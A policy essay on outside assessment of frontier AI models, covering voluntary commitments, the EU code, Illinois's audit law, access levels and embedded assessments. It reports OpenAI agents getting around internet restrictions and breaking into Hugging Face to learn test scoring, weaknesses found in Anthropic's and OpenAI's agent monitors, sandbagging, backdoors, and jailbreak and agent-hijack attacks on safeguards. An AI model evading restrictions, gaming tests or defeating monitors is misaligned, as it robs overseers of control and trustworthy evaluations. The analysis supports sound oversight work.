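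Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test a model's biological knowledge before every launch and then get a senior manager's approval. A compliance auditor who finds test results dated before the launch and the manager's signature will pass the developer. But the developer may have tested a version of the model that refused most of the questions. The low score would then be poor evidence of how dangerous the model is, and the developer never promised a better test. A developer with a harmless model can also fail an audit by missing a deadline.

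Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents shows the difference between confirming that a safeguard exists and testing how well it works. An auditor who asked in March 2026 only whether Anthropic had such monitoring would have found that it did, but METR discovered new vulnerabilities in it that month.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment was to red-team new models internally and with outsiders. For every major release, the companies promised to draw on independent experts and to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, tool use, self-replication, and social harms such as bias. They also promised to publish reports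 with the results of adversarial testing.

These commitments required tests of models, but the White House didn't define how much testing was enough. The original wording also covered only models more powerful than any already released. Read literally, it didn't apply to a company's new model if a competitor had already released a better one. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

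In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the 16 companies had kept their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence only in what each company had published by the end of 2024, excluding press reports, leaks and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

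On average, companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average for the three red-teaming indicators was only 35%. The table shows these three and the indicator on publishing the results of adversarial tests.

| Indicator | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
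| External red-teaming | 8: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Red-teaming of all the listed risks | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Published results of adversarial tests | 5: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |

A company whose name is missing may still have kept its promise, as Wang and colleagues left companies out when they found too little public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish what they did. The count of eight for external red-teaming may also be slightly low. Amazon received no credit because the researchers found no evidence, but they recorded in their notes on another indicator that Amazon said it used external red teaming but did not give the results.

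The study also can't show how much testing the commitments caused. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before it made the promise. The companies that signed first scored higher on average than those that joined in September, 69% against 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future ones specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them and require companies to report on it publicly.

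In May 2024, 16 companies signed another set of voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul, including new signatories such as xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to Wang and colleagues, the commitments were meant to improve risk management, increase accountability and ensure enough transparency towards outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks the core component of the commitments, so each company wrote the detailed promises itself. Signing did not guarantee outside testing. Z.ai commissioned none before it released GLM-5, and xAI named no assessor for Grok 4.1.

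### Promises that developers write for themselves

Most developers' frameworks let them decide when to use outsiders, which leaves an auditor little to check. OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind will use external evaluations "as appropriate" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

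Anthropic makes a firmer promise about external review of its risk reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, an independent third party must review a report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges that it has "significantly redacted" the report. GovAI considers the "highly capable" threshold a very high bar.

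Under these conditions alone, Anthropic could publish an unredacted report on a highly capable model without outside review. The condition about redactions makes some sense, because a reviewer can read what the public can't, but an unredacted report can still omit important evidence. In the 2025 pilot, METR's questions led Anthropic to find a mistake about the model's training that readers could not have found even in an unredacted report.

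Anthropic closed part of this gap in April 2026 by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has a section on external review. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026 probably went beyond what the original conditions required, since the models they covered are unlikely to have met such strict conditions.

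External reviews of risk reports mainly assess danger. Anthropic's framework also provides for third parties to check whether the company follows its own procedures, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted. However, Anthropic can rewrite the framework, which went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months. A change in April strengthened outside review, but a later one could weaken it, and auditors would then check compliance only with the weaker promise.

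In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. One company could keep this pledge by hiring an audit firm to check its procedures, and another by having Apollo Research test its models. Although nobody can enforce the accord, OpenAI has already cited it as a reason for commissioning embedded assessments. Earlier in September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had separately pledged to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices.

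### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm from the most advanced models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

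Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent outsiders test their models, in addition to testing them internally. The outside tests form part of the full risk assessment for a model, so they follow the development of models rather than a yearly schedule. The code lists four risks that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
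- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Outsiders' tests must meet the same standards as the developer's. They must be reproducible, use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and examine whether safeguards hold up under attack. Developers may not store or analyse the assessors' test data without permission, which is similar to the guarantee that the UK AI Security Institute wants. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, whereas SecureBio had four with GPT-6 Astra. The gap suggests how much more time assessors might get if companies followed the example closely. It doesn't prove a breach, partly because the 20 days include designing the tests and SecureBio already had tests it could use.

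A signatory can skip outside testing in two situations. One is when it considers the new model similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. For example, a cheaper version of an existing model needs no outside tests if the developer can foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, if it scores no higher on quick benchmarks, and if the developer knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The code allows small increases in ability that don't materially add to the risk.

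This exception saves scarce assessors for the models that need them, and a clear advance in ability should disqualify a model from it. The exception works less well for changes in behaviour, because quick benchmarks may not reveal that a new version deceives its users more often, and the developer has to consider only the differences it knows about or could reasonably foresee. A developer could therefore skip the assessment that would have uncovered the problem. The reference model may never have had an outside assessment, because the code accepts models that were on the market before July 2025 if the developer knows them well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable.

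Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the exception as covering models "already proven comparably safe". This makes the exception sound stricter than it is, because the code requires the developer to make its own comparison, with a margin for uncertainty, but doesn't require proof.

The other exception applies when the developer started looking early for a qualified assessor, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't find one. It can then proceed without an outside assessment, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Only a few dozen organisations can do this work, so a developer could plausibly need this exception.

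The code requires signatories to tell the public much less than they tell regulators. Signatories send a full report on each model to the Commission's AI Office and must provide detailed descriptions of their tests if the office asks. They need only publish a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code's rule on publication doesn't require them to release an assessor's own report.

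### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on safety and transparency for large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three. All of them use thresholds of 10²⁶ computing operations in training and more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act adds a third threshold, a computing cost of more than $100 million. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027.

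Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but Illinois does. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. The bill passed the state's Senate 52–5 and its House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

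From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that one incident involving a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also summarize how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments when they release a new model, and hire an independent auditor every year.

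Only the audit requirement directly forces a developer to hire anyone. A company could meet the requirement to disclose outsiders' role in assessing its model by truthfully reporting that they had none. But if its framework promised outside tests, the company would have to have them done, because the act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks.

Illinois and the European code require different kinds of assessment.

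| | EU code of practice | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | The model's risks and safeguards | Whether the developer has substantially complied, and its internal controls |
| When | As part of the full risk assessment for a model | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later |
| Expertise | Knowledge of the risk and experience of testing models | Competence as an auditor, including experience of employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety |
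| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | No financial interest of either party in the other; pay can't depend on the result |
| Access | Adequate access to the model, information, time and computing power | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
| What the public sees | The developer's summary of results | A summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report |

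Assessments under the European code come closer to showing whether a model is dangerous, but readers may see little of the outside assessor's work. In Illinois, readers will see much more of the assessment, though it may not involve running the model at all. The auditor must describe its methods, the information it reviewed, its conflicts of interest and any material departure from the rules. The developer has 30 days to publish the report. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why.

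An Illinois audit could still address some questions about how dangerous a model is, because it covers the act's whole section on safety frameworks, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claimed publicly that its model adds almost nothing to the risk of a biological attack, the auditor would have to examine the evidence for that claim, not just confirm that a manager approved it, and might need a biologist's help. However, the ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time, so a developer can be wrong about the danger and still comply.

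How deeply auditors look will depend on professional standards that hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but the developer sets its own capability thresholds, and the act sets no upper limit on them. An auditor could recommend a lower threshold only as part of advice on improving compliance.

The scope of the audit is also somewhat unclear. Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the act, but the bill refers only to the section on frameworks. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so a cautious auditor might check compliance with both.

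A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. Those maximums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the act covers, which takes in just over $500 million. For the largest developers, the fine would matter much less than the publicity.

Illinois enacted its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The act lets a developer follow a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to those in Illinois. Congress could still override the act with a weaker law.

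In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) reported that two federal legislators, one from each party, had released a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, large developers would hire independent verification organisations to audit them, and the federal government would license and oversee those organisations. Licensing would give the government some control over who qualifies as an auditor, whereas in Illinois the developer chooses any firm that meets the conditions in the state's act. Virginia has passed a law directing its officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would work.

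### Do obligations raise or lower the standard?

The main argument for a legal duty is that some developers won't commission an assessment without one. By the end of 2024, only half of the companies that had promised the White House outside red-teaming had published enough evidence of it to satisfy Wang and colleagues. A law with penalties should do better than voluntary commitments, but the audits that Illinois's law requires don't begin until 2028, so nobody can yet measure how well it works. It may influence companies sooner, since Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one.

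Compliance audits can also catch failures that tests of a model can't. Even a good test of Grok 4's hacking skills, for example, wouldn't have revealed that xAI broke its promise to share evaluation results. An Illinois auditor who found such a failure would have to describe it, explain it and, where useful, recommend how to prevent another.

The danger is that developers will do only what the text requires. In Illinois, a developer will write the framework that its auditor later checks it against, so it can be penalised for breaking any specific promise it includes. Its lawyers will have good reason to replace "we will commission three outside assessments before launch" with "we will use outside assessors as appropriate". Such wording was already common in 2025, before any Illinois auditor could check a framework.

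Some developers now do more than they promise, so they have room to cut back. Google DeepMind, for example, could drop most of its outside tests and still satisfy an auditor. But it may not. A developer that tests to find dangerous faults or to reassure customers will still have those reasons in 2028, and a law that requires an audit doesn't forbid more ambitious assessments. A company that hires outsiders mainly because others expect it to is more likely to cut back, since it could point to a clean audit instead.

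Competition for skilled people could have a similar effect. If audit firms hire the specialists who now test models, developers will find it harder to commission those tests. The effect may be small if most audit work goes to people skilled at checking records and internal controls, who are easier to find than experts in scheming or virology.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, propose assessing both compliance and danger. Their assessors would check whether a developer's monitors cover its AI agents' important activity and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff respond properly to the flags. A compliance auditor could confirm that staff had reviewed every flag on time even if the monitors had missed the worst behaviour. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to publish a plan for adopting the assessors' recommendations and to report on their progress.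 That would turn a finding about danger into a new promise, which a later audit could check.

Illinois's law requires the responsible state agency to produce its first annual report by 1 January 2029, and the report can recommend changes to the law. The first audits should be public by then or soon after. If they show that developers keep their promises but promise very little, legislators could set minimum standards for frameworks or require outside tests of the models.

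## How do access, timing and publication terms follow from the aim?

The invented model from earlier answered 57 of 100 biology questions correctly, and its developer had set the capability threshold at 60. The developer could have four reasons to commission outsiders, and each would require very different terms. It might want an assessor to confirm that the model is below the threshold. It might add safeguards as a precaution and ask outsiders to try to break them. If it employs no virologists, it might hire some to judge how much the model would help a novice. If it falls under a law like the one in Illinois, it must hire an auditor every year.

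| | Confirm the claim | Attack the safeguards | Supply biology expertise | Annual audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the evidence show that the model is below the threshold? | Can a determined user get dangerous help past the safeguards? | How much would the model help a novice? | Did the developer follow its framework and the law? |
| Method | Review of the test design, then reruns | Adversarial testing | Virologists try their own scenarios and rate the answers | Checks of records, interviews with staff |
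| Access | Questions, scoring rules, transcripts and the version the developer tested | The model with its launch safeguards, and a list of known weaknesses | A helpful-only model | Unredacted documents and staff, perhaps no model |
| Timing | Design review before the tests, reruns before the release decision | When the safeguards are nearly final, and again after repairs | Before the developer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold | After the period it covers |
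| First reader | Managers who decide on release | Engineers who maintain the safeguards | The developer's biology team | The developer's board and compliance staff |
| Publication | Reasoning and verdict, without the test questions | Results after repairs, without working attacks | Perhaps a summary in the system card | A summary and a redacted report |
| Meaning of a clean result | The test was sound and the score was right | These testers found no way through with the effort they made | These experts saw little help in the scenarios they tried | The developer kept its rules, which may be weak |

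The four assessors could reach different results without any of them making a mistake. Reruns might confirm the score of 57, while the virologists find that the model is excellent at explaining failed experiments, which none of the 100 questions covered. The attackers might get past the safeguards in an afternoon. The auditor could still pass the developer, because the developer promised a test and a set of safeguards in its framework and delivered both. Readers can learn little from an announcement that "an outside assessment found no problems" unless they know which of the four assessments the developer commissioned.

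### What each level of access lets an assessor conclude

For GPT-5, testers' access largely depended on what they were assessing. OpenAI gave biology and cyber testers versions of the model with and without safeguards, so they could measure its underlying ability. Several other organisations could read the model's chain of thought, which helped them look for sandbagging and scheming.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to make access arrangements easier to compare. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

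| Level | What the assessor can do | Information from the developer | Business days | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts, read answers and chains of thought, use helpful-only versions, switch filters off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, statements about internal test results | At least 20 | Basic assurance, with only obvious weaknesses likely to appear |
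| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on the assessor's own data, see the probabilities behind its answers, see how filters respond | Also detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 | A more reliable estimate of ability and a more targeted test of safeguards |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also read and change the model's internal activity, inspect the filters directly | Also full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | The most accurate estimate, including behaviour that prompts alone can miss |

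The probabilities available at AL2 could save the assessor of the invented model many runs. With AL1 access, the assessor can only ask the 100 questions and count the correct answers. If *pᵢ* is the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly, the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of √Σ*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is about 5 points when every *pᵢ* is 0.57. The assessor then needs about 25 runs to get the standard error of the average down to 1 point. With AL2 access, and if the questions are multiple-choice, the assessor can read each *pᵢ* directly and add them up to get the expected score in one pass. This doesn't work if the model reasons before it answers, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

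A model may avoid dangerous biology because of safety training or because it is sandbagging. Retraining it a little on similar material may reveal more of its knowledge, which gives the assessor a better upper estimate of what an attacker could extract. AL3 access may also reveal a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. An assessor could send millions of prompts without finding the trigger.

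In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. This model access is roughly AL1. OpenAI also provided a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside assessor had yet tried white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire's agreement in November to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models seems to change that.

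Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for larger jumps or when the decision to deploy depends on the result. A model three points below its threshold would probably warrant at least AL2. But a developer can mix the levels, using its aim as a guide. The confirmatory assessor needs full test reports and transcripts more than access to the model's internal activity. The virologists need little beyond a helpful-only model. The levels fit an audit poorly because Charnock and colleagues designed them for tests of dangerous capabilities, while an auditor mostly needs records of decisions.

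### Why developers withhold access

Some of the reasons concern security. An assessor who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and attackers could use the assessor's notes if they leaked. A dishonest employee of the assessor could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Transcripts of biology tests may contain dangerous details about pathogens.

Developers also limit access to protect trade secrets. Competitors would like to know how a developer selects its training data, and output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Assessors who work for several developers may unintentionally pass on what they have learned. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared in autumn 2026 that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included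 having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let assessors reach it through a controlled interface, show documents in a secure room, and issue accounts that expire. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly achievable. Their case is stronger for access to models than for access to information, because assessors will remember what they read after their access ends.

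Cases are harder when a trade secret is also evidence about risk. For example, knowing whether the developer removed virology papers from the training data helps an assessor judge what the model could have learned, but it would also help a competitor understand how the developer built the model. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

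The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. This works well for the virologists, whose needs the developer can predict. It works less well for a confirmatory review, because reviewers often discover what they need only after seeing part of the evidence, as METR did in its 2025 sabotage review.

### Matching the test set-up to the claim

Results also depend on the harness, OpenAI's term for the prompts, tools, memory and other software through which a model works on a task. The right harness and budget depend on which of OpenAI's three kinds of claim the assessor is testing.

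To support a claim about a model's strongest capability, testers need the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important details of a long session as it grows. A tester who left compaction out would have underestimated the model.

The token budget, which limits how many word fragments a model can read and write during a test, can matter as much as the harness. According to OpenAI, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks.

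Testing a claim about safeguards requires the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could make. When the UK institute attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted a reusable bypass into the conversation and kept it there from one turn to the next. Testers who typed each prompt by hand might have concluded that the attack was weaker than it was. But if the developer is worried about amateurs, a test with an enormous budget will overstate the danger.

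To compare two models, an assessor has to test them with the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness, or the same small set of harnesses. METR measures time horizons this way, and it retested models when it moved its tests to new software so that the figures stayed comparable. A shared harness may suit one model better than another, though, and the comparison can still underestimate what both can do.

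The claim that the invented model is below its threshold is about the most the model can do. An assessor who reruns the developer's test with the developer's harness can confirm the score of 57 without confirming that claim. An improvement a tenth as large as the one in the UK institute's test would take the model past 60. Biology questions may benefit less from a bigger budget than hacking does, since a model can often check whether a hack has worked. But with a margin of three points, the assessor would need to try a bigger budget before agreeing with the developer.

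OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $50 and the model succeeds one time in ten, an attacker pays $500 per success on average. A serious attacker can afford that, so a 10% success rate in a system card may look more reassuring than it should.

OpenAI does not apply this scheme to claims about a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives people. It says such claims need more work because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change how the model misbehaves.

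### When each assessment should happen

A methodology review should happen early, ideally before the developer runs the tests. If the invented model has already scored 57 when a reviewer points out that ten questions are badly written, the developer has to choose which ones to replace while knowing that a few more points would take the model over the threshold. Even an honest developer will find it hard to make that choice fairly. An earlier review avoids this problem because nobody yet knows which corrections will raise the score.

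Safeguard tests need a nearly final system because a small change to a filter can open or close a route for attackers. Earlier access can still be useful to testers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access to ChatGPT agent helped CAISI's team learn how the product worked. The team later attacked the released version and found two new security vulnerabilities.

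CAISI first thought that other protections in the product prevented attackers from exploiting these two vulnerabilities. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

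Giving assessors both early and late versions is a sensible compromise. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The assessors could use the early versions to adapt their tests and the late ones for the results that mattered.

The virologists' deadline depends on what the developer wants from them. If they are helping to decide which dangers to test for, they should do so before anyone writes the questions. If they are rating the model itself, they have to wait for a version with roughly its final ability, but should still finish before the developer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

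Audits cover past conduct because an auditor can't check whether a developer followed its procedures until the developer has had time to follow or break them. An audit in January is too late to prevent a badly tested launch the previous March, but the auditor can compare all of a year's launches and may find that managers repeatedly approved releases before the test results arrived. An assessor who saw only one model would probably miss that pattern.

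### Short testing windows

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, and that outside assessors of Claude Sonnet 4 had only a week. In January 2026, they knew of no developer that had given outside assessors more than 20 business days. Many assessments therefore don't meet AL1's time requirement, even when the assessor has all the model access that AL1 requires.

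With three weeks or less, assessors usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They can find obvious weaknesses, but they can't be very confident in a clean result. Apollo worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested. More time alone might not have resolved this doubt. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full reports and transcripts of the developer's own tests could help assessors distinguish good behaviour from awareness of a test.

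A short testing window harms some commissioned assessments more than others. Running 100 questions 25 times takes little human effort, so a simple replication could fit into a few days. Virologists who had to invent scenarios, or attackers facing a new kind of safeguard, would need much more time.

METR and Redwood Research also had little time for their investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Reuters reports that they first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The work grew to six days over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

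The three researchers had far more material than they could read, even in six days. In their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with significantly worse judgment than a human researcher. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers stood by their findings, but they could have checked more of the agents' work with more time or more people.

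A longer window can delay a launch, and the developer has to spare staff to answer questions. The model may also change so much during 20 business days that the assessor tests something quite different from the released version. Better access can partly make up for a shorter window, as when output probabilities replace repeated runs. More documents don't save time in the same way, because the assessor has to read them.

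### OpenAI's contract terms of 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI published three illustrative excerpts from its agreements with pre-deployment assessors. The terms vary across the excerpts, and OpenAI didn't say which assessors had signed which.

One excerpt lets assessors use their work non-commercially for research, teaching and academic publication. They must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI must review and approve the text in writing before publication. Confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work the assessor created using the models. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the proposed publication date.

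The definition also covers individual versions and snapshots of a model, which matters for safety tests. Suppose an assessor finds before launch that a helpful-only version of the invented model scores 63, above the threshold. The launch wouldn't make this result publishable, because the helpful-only version is never released to the public. The assessor could repeat the test on the public version, but that version might refuse many of the questions and score much lower.

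Another, stricter excerpt makes all the assessor's work confidential, along with the terms of the agreement. The only exceptions are for information that was already public, that the assessor can show it already had, or that came from someone entitled to share it. An assessor who signed this contract could not tell readers what it was barred from publishing.

The remaining excerpt gives assessors more freedom to disclose what they learn. They can publish non-commercial research on versions already on general release, and other information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret. They can also disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as they try to limit the disclosure. But two years is a long time for a frontier model, so a warning about its biological knowledge would have little practical use by then.

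Under the strictest of these terms, assessors could say almost nothing about their findings without OpenAI's approval, while the most generous terms let them publish tests of the released product. None of the excerpts expressly gives assessors the right to say publicly that OpenAI has refused permission.

These terms suit some commissions better than others. The virologists are helping the developer make its own decision, so confidentiality does little harm as long as the developer doesn't cite their work as independent support. Attackers have good reason to keep a working attack secret until the developer has fixed the safeguards, but not to conceal the existence of the weakness indefinitely. The terms are worst for confirmation because they can let the developer block unfavourable verdicts and publish only favourable ones.

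### How the terms have changed

In June 2026, most of these restrictions still applied to METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the review. It could freely publish anything based only on information that had since become public.

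OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The informal understanding seems to have worked well in this case, but METR would have had no contract to rely on if OpenAI had stopped honouring it.

OpenAI said in September that assessors should control their findings. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said it let evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish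 but reserved the right to approve reports from new ones.

The agreements of November 2026 gave at least one assessor clearly better terms than those in the 2025 excerpts. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Zvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These terms apply to an embedded assessment and may not extend to ordinary pre-launch tests. Another of the November agreements keeps one of the old restrictions by barring Transluce from publishing its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

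## What were Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded assessments of 2026 for?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies and gave them different jobs. One researcher attacked a monitoring system. Three others tried to explain why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Under agreements signed in November, assessors were to check claims about models' behaviour, judge the quality of OpenAI's tests, or help its researchers debug models in training.

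Charnock and colleagues expect an embedded assessment to give outsiders "employee-like access". Much of the work called embedded assessment in 2026 gave assessors less access, and how much that matters depends on what each assessment was for.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March, a METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's agent monitoring in a pilot exercise. Charnock and colleagues count it as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. According to METR (2026), such exercises are useful because they uncover vulnerabilities and teach both sides how to place outside evaluators inside an AI company.

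METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had not known about, and some had been fixed by the time METR published its account. None severely undermined the main claims in the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had reviewed earlier that month. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with an ordinary account or a reviewer with only Anthropic's documents would probably not have found it. Its discovery is the best evidence from the pilot that working inside a company helps assessors find problems.

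The exercise also produced material that Anthropic could use to improve its monitors, including records of AI agents carrying out covert attacks. Anthropic received a 26-page report. Only some of METR's staff could read it, in redacted form, and the public got an outline.

Such secrecy is reasonable when the aim is to fix a monitoring system, because a list of its weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to evade it. But the secrecy leaves readers with little idea of how serious the weaknesses were. One person working for three weeks on part of the system also can't establish how much misbehaviour the whole system would catch.

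### Six days at OpenAI

The purpose of OpenAI's first embedded assessment was to explain the attack on Hugging Face. The company's agents carried out the attack during internal testing in July, after getting around restrictions on their internet access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated on site in July and August. On 28 July, METR published a guide to such investigations, covering the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

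The investigators reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. If the investigators are right, a developer that only guarded its answer keys better would not address the main cause.

The investigators had limited means of testing this explanation because, as Charnock and colleagues note, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had to infer the agents' aims from records that OpenAI supplied. If they had been able to query the model, they could have told it how the scoring worked and watched whether it still tried to break out.

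Being on site still helped, because the investigators could ask how OpenAI had put its datasets together and follow up on gaps. Remote investigators can do this too, but each request for sensitive material is likely to take longer.

After using embedded outsiders to explain a failure, OpenAI commissioned work much closer to Anthropic's pilot, to look for possible future failures. According to METR's list of publications, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published its account on 22 October.

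### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. His stated aim was to verify that developers follow their own safety practices, which is closer to the aim of a compliance audit than to those of the March pilot or the Hugging Face investigation. However, an auditor with access to live systems can check much more than records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by pledging to give independent evaluators employee-like access, but only Amodei's pledge included an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support for the approach.

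Apollo Research set out the technical case later that month. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe dangers may come from models a developer uses only internally, for example if a misaligned model tampers with its successor. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere it runs a model. An assessor who receives only a copy of the model can't check any of this.

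Apollo was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still good, and the March pilot supports it.

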